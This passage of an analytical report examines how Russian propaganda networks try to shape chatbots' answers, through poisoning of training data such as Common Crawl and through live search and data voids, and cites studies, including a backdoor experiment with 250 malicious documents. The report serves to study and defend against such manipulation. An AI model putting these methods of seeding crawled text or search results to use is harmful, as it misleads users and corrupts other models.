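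Bloomberg also found a website for an invented think tank, the "World Center for Strategic Studies". The site carried an altered version of a paper presented at a French research institute, with an added conclusion that Europe was in political and economic crisis. A chatbot searching for expert opinion could plausibly mistake such a page for a real study, but so could a journalist.

The Wikimedia Foundation's lawyer Jacob Rogers told Bloomberg that copies of Wikipedia rarely last because they lack the editors to keep them up to date. This is a good reason to doubt that people will adopt the SDA's versions, but a weaker objection if the copies are meant for AI models, since a site could influence a model's training data without becoming popular.

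### The same files contain plans for reaching people

Even the imitation encyclopedia was meant to attract human readers. The Armenian proposal included a forecast of 5,000 visitors a day within three months, and the site's editors were to find the most-read pages and insert their messages there.

Much of the rest of Project 2026 is ordinary publishing and social media work. One part, "Russian Wave", was to run websites in Russian, German and French. Its monthly targets included 200 long articles, 200 news items and 500 illustrations, plus 100 posts per country on each of five social networks. Another part, "Yerevan First!", was to publish ten videos a month. An agency writing mainly for language models would have little reason to order hundreds of illustrations.

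The agency also planned to collect posts from 10,000 accounts of opinion leaders, to help it place 2,000 social media messages for what it called "narrative injection". In France, it wanted to monitor 100 opposition politicians and republish 30 to 40 of their posts a day.

Some of the work took place offline. VSquare, an investigative site covering Central Europe, reports that the files call operations against the West "cognitive strikes", some of which were acts of vandalism. Lyndell's investigation, which draws on hacked correspondence between the SDA and the Kremlin, covers the Stars of David that Russian agents painted on Paris buildings in 2023. The SDA collected reports about the graffiti in a folder of results for the Presidential Administration.

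### Why the agency's own claims need caution

That folder also contained articles debunking the story of Zelenskyy's yacht. The agency apparently considered these refutations a success, or at least worth showing to its client.

Its audience figures need similar care because they include views of posts by paid contractors. In September 2025, it claimed 86 million views for a false story that Zelenskyy had bought his mother two apartments in Dubai's Burj Khalifa, including 10 million from posts by 19 "project contractors". RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* also connects the story to the agency. For another story, about a French villa that Pashinyan had supposedly bought, it claimed 10.6 million views. Paid contractors accounted for about 2 million of those, or nearly a fifth.

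The SDA has a clear motive to exaggerate, because the Kremlin decides whether to fund its projects. JAMnews reports that one research centre in Egypt was to cost 5 million roubles a month. FinChannel reports that in files from an earlier leak, the SDA took credit for an anti-Zelenskyy meme that Elon Musk shared and that drew 86,000 reshares. Lyndell judges that the team has had "more failures than successes".

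The same motive applies to the AI plans. By 2026, influencing ChatGPT was a fashionable service to offer clients, and a Kremlin official would find it hard to check whether the agency had met its target of six "trained" platforms a month. The documents are strong evidence that the agency wanted to influence AI models, or at least wanted the Kremlin to think it could, but much weaker evidence that it devoted most of its effort to this or that it succeeded.

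### Campaigns still aimed at people

In reports, "Russian AI propaganda" often means propaganda made with AI rather than propaganda made for AI models to read. Propaganda made with AI is common and mostly has a human audience. On 19 November 2026, for example, Ukraine's military intelligence service described AI-made videos about elections in Central Europe, according to InternetUA's *ГУР* (2026). The videos carry the logos of well-known media, and invented presenters read false claims about European politicians. Russian operators post the videos in bulk on social networks.

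Such videos may be better than RT at reaching some Europeans. In *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns* (2026), published by the British think tank RUSI, RUSI researcher Sophie Williams-Dunning points out that the videos give Moscow some plausible deniability, which RT and Sputnik never had.

The Carnegie Endowment's *In the Kremlin’s AI Propaganda Blitz, the Noise Is the Signal* (2026), by Ilya Klishin, describes Russia's AI-driven campaigns as fragmented, chaotic and often illogical. Klishin argues that this can help the Kremlin, because contradictory posts look more like a real public debate. That benefit depends on people seeing the posts.

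The Russian operation that researchers call Storm-1516 spreads invented scandals and has been especially active. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) traced 45 of its campaigns against Armenia since spring 2025. Their stories ranged from assassinations to marriage scandals and reached millions of social media users. CheckFirst's *Noise Without Effect* (2026) found that French TikTok users who searched for Pashinyan's name in the same period saw mostly hostile content, some of it AI-generated.

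These stories can end up in chatbots too. Lawfare distinguishes between stories that spread so widely that they enter search results by accident, such as Storm-1516's, and deliberate attempts to corrupt a model, such as the Pravda network's. A chatbot repeating a Storm-1516 story is therefore poor evidence that the story's creators had chatbots in mind.

Other operations still depend on face-to-face deception. In October 2026 OpenAI exposed one that it named "Dark Clark", which targeted several Latin American countries from Russia. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes how the operators impersonated officials, tricked schools into holding events that the operation could use for anti-Ukrainian propaganda, and planted false stories in legitimate media. They used ChatGPT to translate, edit and write reports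 for their superiors.

Carl Miller, who co-wrote a study of chatbots for the British think tank Demos, believes that influence operations are gradually moving from social networks to AI services, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). He may be right about the direction, but the study analysed 3,000 chatbot answers, which can't show how Russian operators divide their time or money. The campaigns of 2026 suggest that they still spend a good deal of both on social media.

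### Which outlets have stopped writing mainly for people?

The Pravda network is the best candidate for an outlet that writes for AI models. It probably does publish mainly for them and for search engines, but it produces almost no original text. Journalists at outlets such as TASS and RT wrote the articles for human readers, most of them in Russia, and an automated site copied them to places where a crawler might find them.

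The Social Design Agency has added AI models to its audiences, and its plans for them are specific enough to take seriously. Its social media posts, videos and graffiti work only if people see them.

There is no good evidence that RT and Sputnik themselves now write for AI models. Neither the leaked files, which come from a contractor, nor the studies of the Pravda network show an editor at either outlet telling staff to write for machines. RT's website still appears to be aimed at human readers. In RT's *В Госдуме рассказали о способах проверки подозрительных публикаций* (2026), published on 1 December, a member of the Russian parliament explains how to recognise "slopaganda", low-quality propaganda made with AI. On the same page, RT invites visitors to subscribe to a newsletter and follow it on Telegram and other social networks, and links to editions in seven other languages, including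 German, French and Spanish. The link to the English edition leads to RT's own mirror, swentr.site.

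## How could propaganda get into a chatbot's answer?

An article can influence a chatbot through training, which takes months or years, or through live search, which can take only hours. Reports about Russian propaganda often don't distinguish between the two, although the evidence for each is quite different.

### From a web page to a trained model

Training begins with a crawler, which follows links from page to page and saves the text. Some AI companies run their own crawlers, and many developers also use Common Crawl, whose monthly releases each contain about 2 billion items, according to DFRLab. A site can help crawlers by publishing a sitemap, which lists its pages, or ask them to stay away through a file called robots.txt. DFRLab thinks the Pravda network's sitemap and permissive robots.txt file partly explain why Common Crawl has saved so many of the network's pages. But ordinary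 news sites also publish sitemaps so that search engines can find their articles.

Developers then throw much of this text away. Filters remove spam and badly written pages, and sometimes whole websites. Another program removes duplicates, keeping one copy. Nearly everything the Pravda network publishes is a copy of something else, but these copies can survive because a machine translation doesn't share its wording with the original, and duplicate removal is often incomplete. FineWeb, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl, removes duplicates within each release but not between releases. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb and its multilingual version. Removing the duplicates between releases as well would have left 58 million.

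Many pages from Russian state media get through the filters. Li and colleagues counted 8.26 million in English, more than from any other country except the United States, and 6.22 million in other languages, more than from any other country. They counted only the outlets' own websites, not sites that copy them. Still, state media from all countries, including public broadcasters such as the BBC, made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each release.

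The model learns from whatever remains. One page among billions usually makes very little difference, though it can matter more if the same wording appears many times or if few other pages cover the subject. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies, which affects what a user sees. A model may have learned a Kremlin story in detail and also learned to call it false, and it could hardly debunk a story it had never come across.

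### What DFRLab found in Common Crawl

Common Crawl held 37 pages from the main English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab expects this concentration of propaganda to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy.

That prediction is much stronger than the numbers support. Even in a single monthly release, 40,000 pages would be about one page in 50,000 before any filtering. Any effect would probably be on narrow subjects that few other sites cover.

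DFRLab also cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. But according to the World Economic Forum, such documents can embed a hidden vulnerability. This is probably much easier than changing a model's account of the war in Ukraine, because the rest of the training data contains a great deal that contradicts the Kremlin but nothing that contradicts a hidden vulnerability.

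DFRLab then tested whether a model had memorised any of the archived text. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued with the rest. They used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Such a model continues whatever text it receives, which makes memorised passages easier to find.

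RT published one of the test articles in January 2023, ten months after the EU ban. The article promoted a false Kremlin story about American and Ukrainian biological laboratories. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year, and the model completed it almost word for word. This would be very hard to explain unless the article, or a copy of it, was in Meta's training data.

In the same test, the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any text from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Doppelgänger campaign, even though Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages in 2023. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have learned from them without memorising them, since models memorise only a small part of their training data.

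DFRLab found another obstacle when it looked at Glassbridge, a group of Chinese propaganda sites. Many of the sites' pages load their text only after a browser has run a program. Common Crawl's crawler does not run such programs, so its archive had saved empty pages. Whether propaganda reaches a model may therefore depend partly on how a website happens to be built.

DFRLab learned nothing about the Pravda network from the test, because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab knew of no newer model that was both large enough and open enough to test in this way. There is good evidence that Pravda pages have reached a major source of training data, but this audit doesn't show that any model has learned from them. The RT result is limited to one article, and a model that can finish an RT article from its first sentence won't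 necessarily repeat the article's claims when someone asks about laboratories in Ukraine.

### Chinese state media in training data

The best evidence that state-controlled text can shift a model's answers comes from China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) combined six studies.

The study compared about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese authorities had scripted or selected for an official app with 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset from which its makers had already removed duplicates. About 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64%, shared long sequences of words with the state articles, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions.

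Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. The rest were on other sites, where people had quoted or copied the official wording. A developer who removed every Chinese state outlet from the dataset would therefore still have most of the matching text.

Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles and gave several GPT and Claude models the first half of each. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases nearly perfectly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

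The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further training Llama 2, an older and fairly small Meta model originally trained on very little Chinese. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Training on ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

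The effect on commercial models is probably smaller than in this experiment. The researchers added thousands of state articles in a row at the end of training, when new text has more influence. They describe the result as a plausible mechanism and don't claim to know how closely the experiment resembles what AI companies do.

The commercial models did show the expected pattern, however. The researchers put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that nine assistants could compare them without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 53%, close to chance. The researchers then compared 37 countries and found that, where the press was less free, models tended to give answers more favourable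 to the government in the local language than in English.

The comparison across countries could have other explanations. For example, people who write in a country's language may like its government more than foreigners do. But the extra-training experiment makes it more likely that state media is at least part of the reason. The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues repeated three of the studies on the newest models available when the paper came out and got similar results. They believe the influence so far has been unintentional.

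### Why Russia may be different

Waight and colleagues expect a state's influence to be strongest when it produces a great deal of text on a subject, uses consistent wording, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to that country. Russia clearly meets the condition on volume, but whether it meets the others is more doubtful.

Russia is not among the 37 countries that Li and colleagues compared, because each had to be home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Many people in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and elsewhere write in Russian, and so do Russian journalists in exile. State media supplied only 1.0% of the Russian-language pages they examined. The Belarusian figure was 7.8%, more than half of it from outlets that the state controls editorially. If Moscow's view of the war has entered models through training, small languages like Belarusian are a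 good place to look for it.

English and French are harder targets, because models have learned from an enormous amount of independent reporting in both. Russian propaganda may also be less consistent than Chinese propaganda. Chinese newspapers print scripts from the central government, while Russian campaigns often spread several incompatible stories about the same event. The Pravda network could make up for some of this by repeating the same articles on many sites, as long as the copies aren't removed from the training data as duplicates.

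In one of the *Nature* results, several models gave more favourable answers about Russia's leaders and institutions when the researchers asked in Chinese instead of English. Russia may therefore be benefiting from Chinese media that it doesn't control.

On this evidence, training is more likely to affect a model's general tone in certain languages than to make it repeat a particular false story in English. A story only a week old can't have reached the model through training.

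### How live search chooses what to read

Live search only affects an answer if the chatbot runs a search, and often it doesn't. Strauss, Yang and colleagues studied about 14,000 logged conversations with search-enabled chatbots for *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*. They found that Gemini answered without fetching any web page 34% of the time and GPT-4o 24% of the time.

If the chatbot does search, it turns the user's question into one or more search queries. A search engine ranks pages partly by how well they match the query and partly by signs that the site is trustworthy. The chatbot's software selects some of these pages and passes their text to the model, which writes a summary and may add links. To influence the answer, a propaganda page must be in the search engine's index and rank high enough for the software to select it. The model must then use the page in its summary,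 though it may have learned during training that the site is unreliable.

Chatbots don't always link to the pages they use. Strauss and colleagues found that Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers. A researcher who counts links to Russian sites could therefore miss pages that influenced an answer but weren't linked.

Li and colleagues tested how propaganda affects chatbots' answers when it does get through. They asked four models which country owned each of 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, and let the models look up articles only in collections the researchers had chosen. When the collection consisted of one country's state media, the answers shifted towards that country's claims, especially if the articles were in English and so aimed at foreigners. State media made the answers agree less with Wikipedia in eight of 16 combinations of model and collection, and more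 in two. Using Wikipedia itself as the collection improved agreement in seven cases out of eight.

The experiment used old models, including GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.1, and a newer model might be less likely to repeat false claims from its sources. Real search engines also return a mixture of pages. The experiment shows what can happen when nearly all the pages on a subject come from one side, which is rare for Crimea but common for a newly invented story.

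### Data voids

Researchers at Microsoft coined the term "data void" for a subject on which few reliable pages exist. Data voids explain why chatbots can be accurate about the war in general but wrong about particular rumours. Sadeghi (2025) gives examples of both in *AI and Data Voids*. When NewsGuard asked the leading chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, all except DeepSeek, which repeated the Chinese government's position, correctly described it as a Russian atrocity. But several chatbots also reported that Jepp Hansen, supposedly a Danish F-16 pilot, had died in a Russian strike on Kryvyi Rih in January 2025 while training Ukrainians. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor.

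The difference comes from how search works. A query about Bucha matches thousands of news reports, court documents and eyewitness accounts, so a few Russian denials have little chance of dominating the results, but a query about Jepp Hansen matches hardly anything except the pages carrying the invented story of his death. Search engines can only rank pages that exist, and the best match for a query isn't necessarily accurate. Ideally, the chatbot would answer that no reliable source has reported the death, but to do that the model has to take into account what is missing from its search results.

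Reliable pages are often missing because journalists rarely write about things that haven't happened. Until a fact-checker notices a false story, only its inventors may have published anything about it. Breaking news creates short-lived gaps like this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a Russia-linked fake video that accused James Talarico, a US Senate candidate, of misconduct. It appeared on 20 October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims.

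Language creates more lasting voids, because a claim that fact-checkers have refuted in English may not have been refuted in Finnish or Gaelic. Sadeghi cites tests by the *Times* of London and a Nordic research group, which found chatbots particularly likely to cite Pravda articles in Finnish, Gaelic, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian.

Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which sells AI companies data for blocking false claims and so benefits if they worry about this. But some of NewsGuard's critics agree about data voids. According to flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a polemical blog post, four researchers from Manchester and Bern found far less repetition than NewsGuard had, and chatbots cited the Pravda network almost only when a question matched stories that appeared nowhere else. Similarly, Greene and Shapiro (2026) report in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* that leading chatbots repeated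 and cited Kremlin propaganda even less often on general questions about Ukraine than on questions about stories the Kremlin was pushing.

Some tests deliberately look for data voids. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that researchers had already found to have little mainstream coverage. This is a sensible way to study the weakness, but it can't show how often ordinary users run into it.

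Few people would ask about Jepp Hansen without a reason, but somebody who had just seen the story on Telegram might well ask, and would probably type in the pilot's name. Searching for that name leads straight to the false reports. Data voids may therefore matter most to people trying to check a rumour they have already heard.

Excluding one unreliable site doesn't make up for a lack of reliable sources on a topic. By May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites, but Sadeghi reports that they were still repeating Russian false claims and citing other propaganda sites instead.

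### Links and Wikipedia

Search engines have long treated links as a sign of quality. If respected websites link to a page, it is more likely to rank well, and crawlers are more likely to find it. A journalist or blogger who links to a Pravda article as a convenient source can therefore raise its search ranking without endorsing it, or even while criticising it.

Wikipedia is especially important because AI developers train on it and chatbots often read it when they search the web. In March 2025, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, an investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, reported 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Nearly four-fifths were on the Russian and Ukrainian versions. The English version had 133, the French 28 and the German 19.

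Most of the links led to crimea-news.com and other older parts of the network, which look more like regional news sites than the newer Pravda addresses do. Many of the Wikipedia pages were biographies or chronologies of the war. Ukrainian Wikipedia even linked to the network's sites on pages documenting Russian military losses. DFRLab suggests that some of the links were part of a strategy to shape the historical record, but it does not identify the editors who added them. Many editors may simply have wanted a source for a date or a name.

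The links themselves probably have less effect than readers might expect from their number. Wikipedia labels its outgoing links so that search engines don't have to count them as recommendations, and models learn mainly from an article's text during training. The greater risk is that an editor adds a false claim to an article and cites a Pravda page to support it. A chatbot could then repeat the claim and cite Wikipedia, and a reader would have to check Wikipedia's footnotes to trace it to Pravda.

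DFRLab also cites figures showing that about 3% of the training text for GPT-3, the 2020 model behind the early ChatGPT, came from Wikipedia and about 60% from Common Crawl. AI companies rarely publish such figures now, so it's hard to say how much either source matters in current models.

### Reputable news sites are shutting out AI crawlers

What a chatbot learns or finds also depends on which other pages are available. Many news publishers now use robots.txt to tell AI crawlers to stay away, often because they don't want AI companies to use their work without paying.

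*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the sites that had a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones shut out at least one AI crawler completely, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The average reputable site named 15.5 AI crawlers in its file, and the average misinformation site fewer than one. The gap had grown quickly, as only 23% of reputable sites were shutting out an AI crawler in September 2023.

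These rules can affect live search as well as training. In May 2025, about 45% of the reputable sites blocked ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses to fetch pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. If a chatbot can't open a newspaper's article about a rumour, it may have to rely on a site that doesn't block it, so publishers may be making data voids larger.

Robots.txt is only a request, though, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues didn't check whether crawlers obeyed it. Earlier research found that the main AI companies' crawlers generally do. The two groups of sites also differ less, or not at all, in how often they actually block crawlers. About a quarter of each group turned away a visitor that identified itself as Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot. And 40% of the reputable sites with a robots.txt file didn't completely ban any AI crawler in it, so chatbots can still draw on a good deal of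 serious journalism.

Li and colleagues found signs of the same change in the training data. Among the English-language state media pages in FineWeb, the share from outlets without editorial independence rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to 93% a year later. The number of pages from these controlled outlets changed relatively little, but pages from independent public broadcasters fell several-fold, probably because those broadcasters had begun to block crawlers. The 93% is somewhat inflated by a 2025 decision to reclassify the US government's foreign broadcasters, such as Voice of America, as controlled. With the 2022 classification, the figure is 82%.

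### A false story about cryptocurrency mining

A story about Ukrainian officials shows how propaganda might get into a chatbot's answer. It came from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. According to Nilsson-Julien, Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded the organisation in 2021, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned it.

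According to InternetUA, the foundation claimed that its months-long investigation had found senior Ukrainian officials involved in a large network of cryptocurrency mines at state power stations. Cryptocurrency mining, which uses computers to earn digital money, consumes a lot of electricity, so Ukrainians who believed the story could blame those officials instead of Russia for their power cuts.

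Other websites helped spread the foundation's material. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) reports that chatbots cited ten of the foundation's articles, including the one about mining, through 437 different links, which made one source look like many. A search for officials mining cryptocurrency at power stations would probably have found several of these pages and very little from reliable outlets, since the story was invented.

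Miller also reports that 98% of the operation's pages that his team examined put no limit on how much text AI crawlers could take. He sees this as evidence that somebody had set the pages up for machines. flyingpenguin objects that a common plug-in for the website software WordPress adds the setting that allows this by default, and that the think tank's own page about the study and the Euronews article reporting it have the same setting. This is a good reason not to treat the setting as proof of intent, but the pages were open to crawlers either way.

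*GEO for Geopolitics*, a 2026 report by Miller, Perry and Devine for the think tank Demos, tested five AI models with questions in English, French and German based on 50 claims from the foundation's articles. When asked about the mining story, the French model Mistral Small 3.2 supported it, citing the foundation's investigation and connecting the "critical state of Ukraine's energy system" with officials close to President Zelenskyy. A reader who didn't recognise the foundation's name could easily have taken it for a genuine human rights group.

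How the story reached the model is less certain. Miller attributes such answers to live search, and the model's citation of the investigation fits that explanation. But flyingpenguin points out that the researchers didn't check whether the models had instead learned the claims during training. The question may also have contributed, since it already contained the claim. Mistral told Nilsson-Julien that the study had used its raw models, which behave differently from Vibe Work, its ready-made assistant with built-in reasoning, so people using that product might have received a different answer.

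Asking the same question with live search switched off would help show why the chatbot supported the story. If the new answer no longer supports it, the story probably came from live search, and excluding the foundation's pages and their copies from the search results might be enough to correct the answer. If the new answer still supports the story, the model either learned the claim in training or accepted the question's premise.

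## Did the European bans cause the turn towards AI?

The Pravda network's sites for Western readers and the Social Design Agency's plans for AI models both appeared after the EU banned RT and Sputnik, but the timing alone does not show that the ban caused them. Russia invaded Ukraine less than a week before the ban took effect, and OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months after it did. Either event could have had the same result without any ban.

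### The order of events

The best source for the network's early history is *Portal Kombat* (2024), the technical report in which the French agency VIGINUM exposed it. VIGINUM found 193 sites in three groups. The oldest, 147 sites dating back as far as March 2013, carried mostly local news for places in Russia and Ukraine. Another 41 sites, for Russian speakers in Ukraine, followed in 2022. The last five sites were for Western countries, in German, French, Polish, Spanish and English. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* dates the earliest articles on the country-specific sites to summer 2023, beginning with Poland, Germany and France.

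| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2013 | Operators create the oldest sites in the network |
| 2 March 2022 | The EU ban on RT and Sputnik takes effect |
| 3 April to 17 December 2022 | Operators create the sites for Russian speakers in Ukraine |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| February and June 2023 | Operators register the five sites for Western countries |
| First half of 2024 | The network spreads to almost every EU country |
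| February 2025 | The American Sunlight Project publishes its report on "LLM grooming" |
| 15 January 2026 | A Social Design Agency plan sets a target for "training" AI platforms |

Baltic Sentinel's *The Kremlin Has Infiltrated Western Chatbots, Including ChatGPT* says that the network appeared in spring 2022, a month after the EU blocked the Kremlin's traditional media. That timing is correct for the sites about Ukraine, but these were in Russian and covered places such as Kherson and Mariupol, where EU law doesn't apply. The sites that a French or German reader might have used instead of RT appeared nearly sixteen months after the ban, whereas RT took only four days to register a mirror of its own site.

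Almost all of the older sites predate ChatGPT, so their operators can't have built them for it. The Western sites came seven months after ChatGPT and could have been built for it, but they closely resemble the sites from 2022. The operators seem to have reused an existing design.

VIGINUM studied the network in late 2023 and said it was trying to reach a wide audience through search engines and automated posts on Telegram and the Russian social network VK. VIGINUM didn't mention AI models when describing the network's methods and targets.

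The network's search methods would have suited chatbots anyway. Its French site did not rank highly on Google for general searches such as "France Ukraine", but it ranked first for "leader palestine syndicate", a narrow query about current events. A chatbot looking up an obscure story runs the same kind of search. So the network could have started to influence chatbots before its operators thought of it, simply because chatbots began to search the web.

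The Pravda network's later growth followed elections more closely than bans. According to DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), sites for almost every EU country appeared before the European elections of June 2024, and others before Georgia's parliamentary election that October. The American Sunlight Project counted 59 domains and subdomains by June 2024, up from the original five. In *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU*, EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, also raised the possibility of a campaign ahead of the European vote.

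### The case for the bans as a cause

The ban took RT and Sputnik off European television and cut them off from most of the Europeans who had come across them through search engines and social media, so Moscow had a reason to look for other ways to distribute their articles. A copy on a domain the EU has not listed can reach both a reader in France and a crawler in California. DFRLab describes the Pravda network as laundering millions of articles from sanctioned outlets and Telegram channels, which is what one would expect if the operators were trying to get round the ban.

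The argument is stronger for chatbots that search the web. If a chatbot relies on search results that leave out rt.com, as Google's do in Europe, it won't find an RT article on RT's own site but may find a copy on a Pravda site. Such copies become more useful as the ban works better on search engines.

The Kremlin also reorganised its foreign propaganda in the year of the ban. Lyndell reports that the Presidential Administration set up the team behind Doppelgänger in 2022 to work on "natively promoting Russian narratives in unfriendly countries". "Unfriendly" is Moscow's term for countries that have imposed sanctions on Russia, and "natively" presumably means in a form that looks local. Such a team would make sense as a replacement for a banned broadcaster, but the Kremlin would also have had good reason to create one at the start of a long war even if RT had stayed on the air.

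The case is much weaker for training data. European internet providers can't stop an American company's crawler from visiting rt.com. DFRLab found an RT article published after the ban in a Meta model's training data, and FineWeb holds millions of pages from Russian state outlets' own websites. Moscow didn't need the Pravda network to get RT into training data, although the network's copies add to the volume and may survive a filter that removes RT's own site.

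Russia was also hiding the origin of its propaganda before the ban. In 2021 the United States sanctioned four outlets, among them the Strategic Culture Foundation, which it accused of helping Russia's intelligence services spread disinformation. Baker and Bengani note that Wikipedia pages in several languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, referred to the foundation. Bernhard (2026) reports in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“*, an investigation for the German newsroom CORRECTIV, that John Mark Dougan, the American who later talked about changing "worldwide AI", began working for a Moscow propaganda centre in 2021. The centre wanted him to look after the website and video streams of a new foundation.

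### Countries and outlets that the ban does not cover

The Pravda network also publishes for countries where people can still watch RT, which suggests that replacing banned outlets is not its only purpose. Its operators launched several sites for French-speaking countries in the Sahel, a region south of the Sahara, even though RT's French channel remained legal in French-speaking Africa after the EU ban. By early 2025 the network had 140 subdomains for more than 83 countries and regions, about three times the number of EU member states.

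These later sites are weaker evidence of why the operators built the first ones, because adding a country takes very little work once the software exists. Europe seems to have been the priority. Re: Russia, an analysis site, cites NewsGuard's count of about 70 sites for European countries and about 30 for countries in Africa, the Pacific, the Middle East, North America, the Caucasus and Asia.

VIGINUM instead says the operators chose the first Western countries because they had publicly supported Ukraine. Most countries that support Ukraine also ban RT, so a list of targets can't easily separate the two explanations. The United States is a useful exception, because it was Ukraine's largest military backer in 2023 and had no ban like the EU's. The operators targeted it from the start, through an English-language site for both the United States and Britain.

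The network's sources are also hard to reconcile with the idea that it simply replaces banned media. VIGINUM names TASS, RIA Novosti and Izvestia among the news organisations that the sites copied in 2023. The EU did not ban RIA Novosti and Izvestia until May 2024. The EU considered adding TASS to the February 2025 sanctions package, according to Baltic Sentinel, but left it out. TASS was still the network's largest source in March 2026. Much of what the network copies is therefore available to Europeans on the original website. The operators may have chosen news agencies mainly because they publish constantly and are easy to copy automatically.

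The Social Design Agency's plans for AI models covered Armenia, which is outside the EU, as well as Germany. The agency's leaked documents also contain proposals for operations against Ukraine and Israel, according to *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, a post on gnidaproject, a blog that tracks Russian influence operations.

Russian operators use false identities outside Europe too. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) describes how Russian and Iranian operations invented journalists to place propaganda in news outlets. The Russian operation, "Dark Clark", targeted Latin America. A story in an established newspaper is more persuasive than the same story on RT, even where RT is legal, so propagandists have a reason to disguise their work even without a ban.

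### Companies and other governments also court chatbots

Many businesses that face no ban want chatbots to cite them. Generative engine optimisation (GEO), which developed from search engine optimisation, is the trade of getting brands mentioned in chatbots' answers. It is well enough known that Demos called its study of Russian propaganda *GEO for Geopolitics*. International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot* reports that Microsoft caught 31 firms trying to make chatbots recommend them. A propagandist could copy these methods or hire someone who sells them.

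Boliński argues that content farms, which publish articles in bulk, have become an ordinary service in the public relations industry. He describes one Russian operation that publishes 17,000 articles a day on 286 websites, and puts Israeli propaganda in the same category. The EU has not banned Israeli media, so if Boliński is right about the Israeli campaigns, they must have a motive other than evading a ban. His article is a commentary, and it is better evidence that the practice is spreading than of what any one government intends.

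State media can also influence a model without anyone planning it. UC San Diego's summary of the *Nature* study on Chinese state media, *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say*, calls this "institutional influence". Wording from Chinese state newspapers ended up in training data without a foreign ban prompting it.

Russia may have a reason unrelated to the European bans for concentrating on other countries' models. Andreyeva points out in *Taming the Machines* that China has globally competitive models such as DeepSeek, which repeats Beijing's position on sensitive subjects, while Russia has none. She concludes that Moscow can only try to influence the text that Western models learn from or find.

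The Kremlin is also worried about its own population. In December 2026 the Kremlin official Boris Rapoport said that more than half of Russians who use AI rely on foreign models, according to Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026). Influencing those models would therefore help Moscow at home as well as abroad. So far, though, the Kremlin has responded at home mainly by making foreign chatbots harder to reach and promoting Russian ones.

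Andreyeva writes that Iran and North Korea use AI to translate and generate propaganda, but that nobody has uncovered a large-scale attempt by either to contaminate AI models. Both countries are under heavy sanctions, so isolation from the West alone doesn't seem to explain why Russia targets the models.

### Did propagandists follow their audience?

A simpler explanation is that propagandists go where people get their news, and some people now get it from chatbots. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people in its international survey use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025. The figure is 17% among the youngest adults and 5% among the oldest. But only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news.

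The growth in chatbot use for news came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe. Such use is not rising in Britain and the United States, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. If Russian propagandists were following the audience, they would have good reasons to write for chatbot users both in Africa, where RT is often legal, and in eastern Europe, where it is mostly banned.

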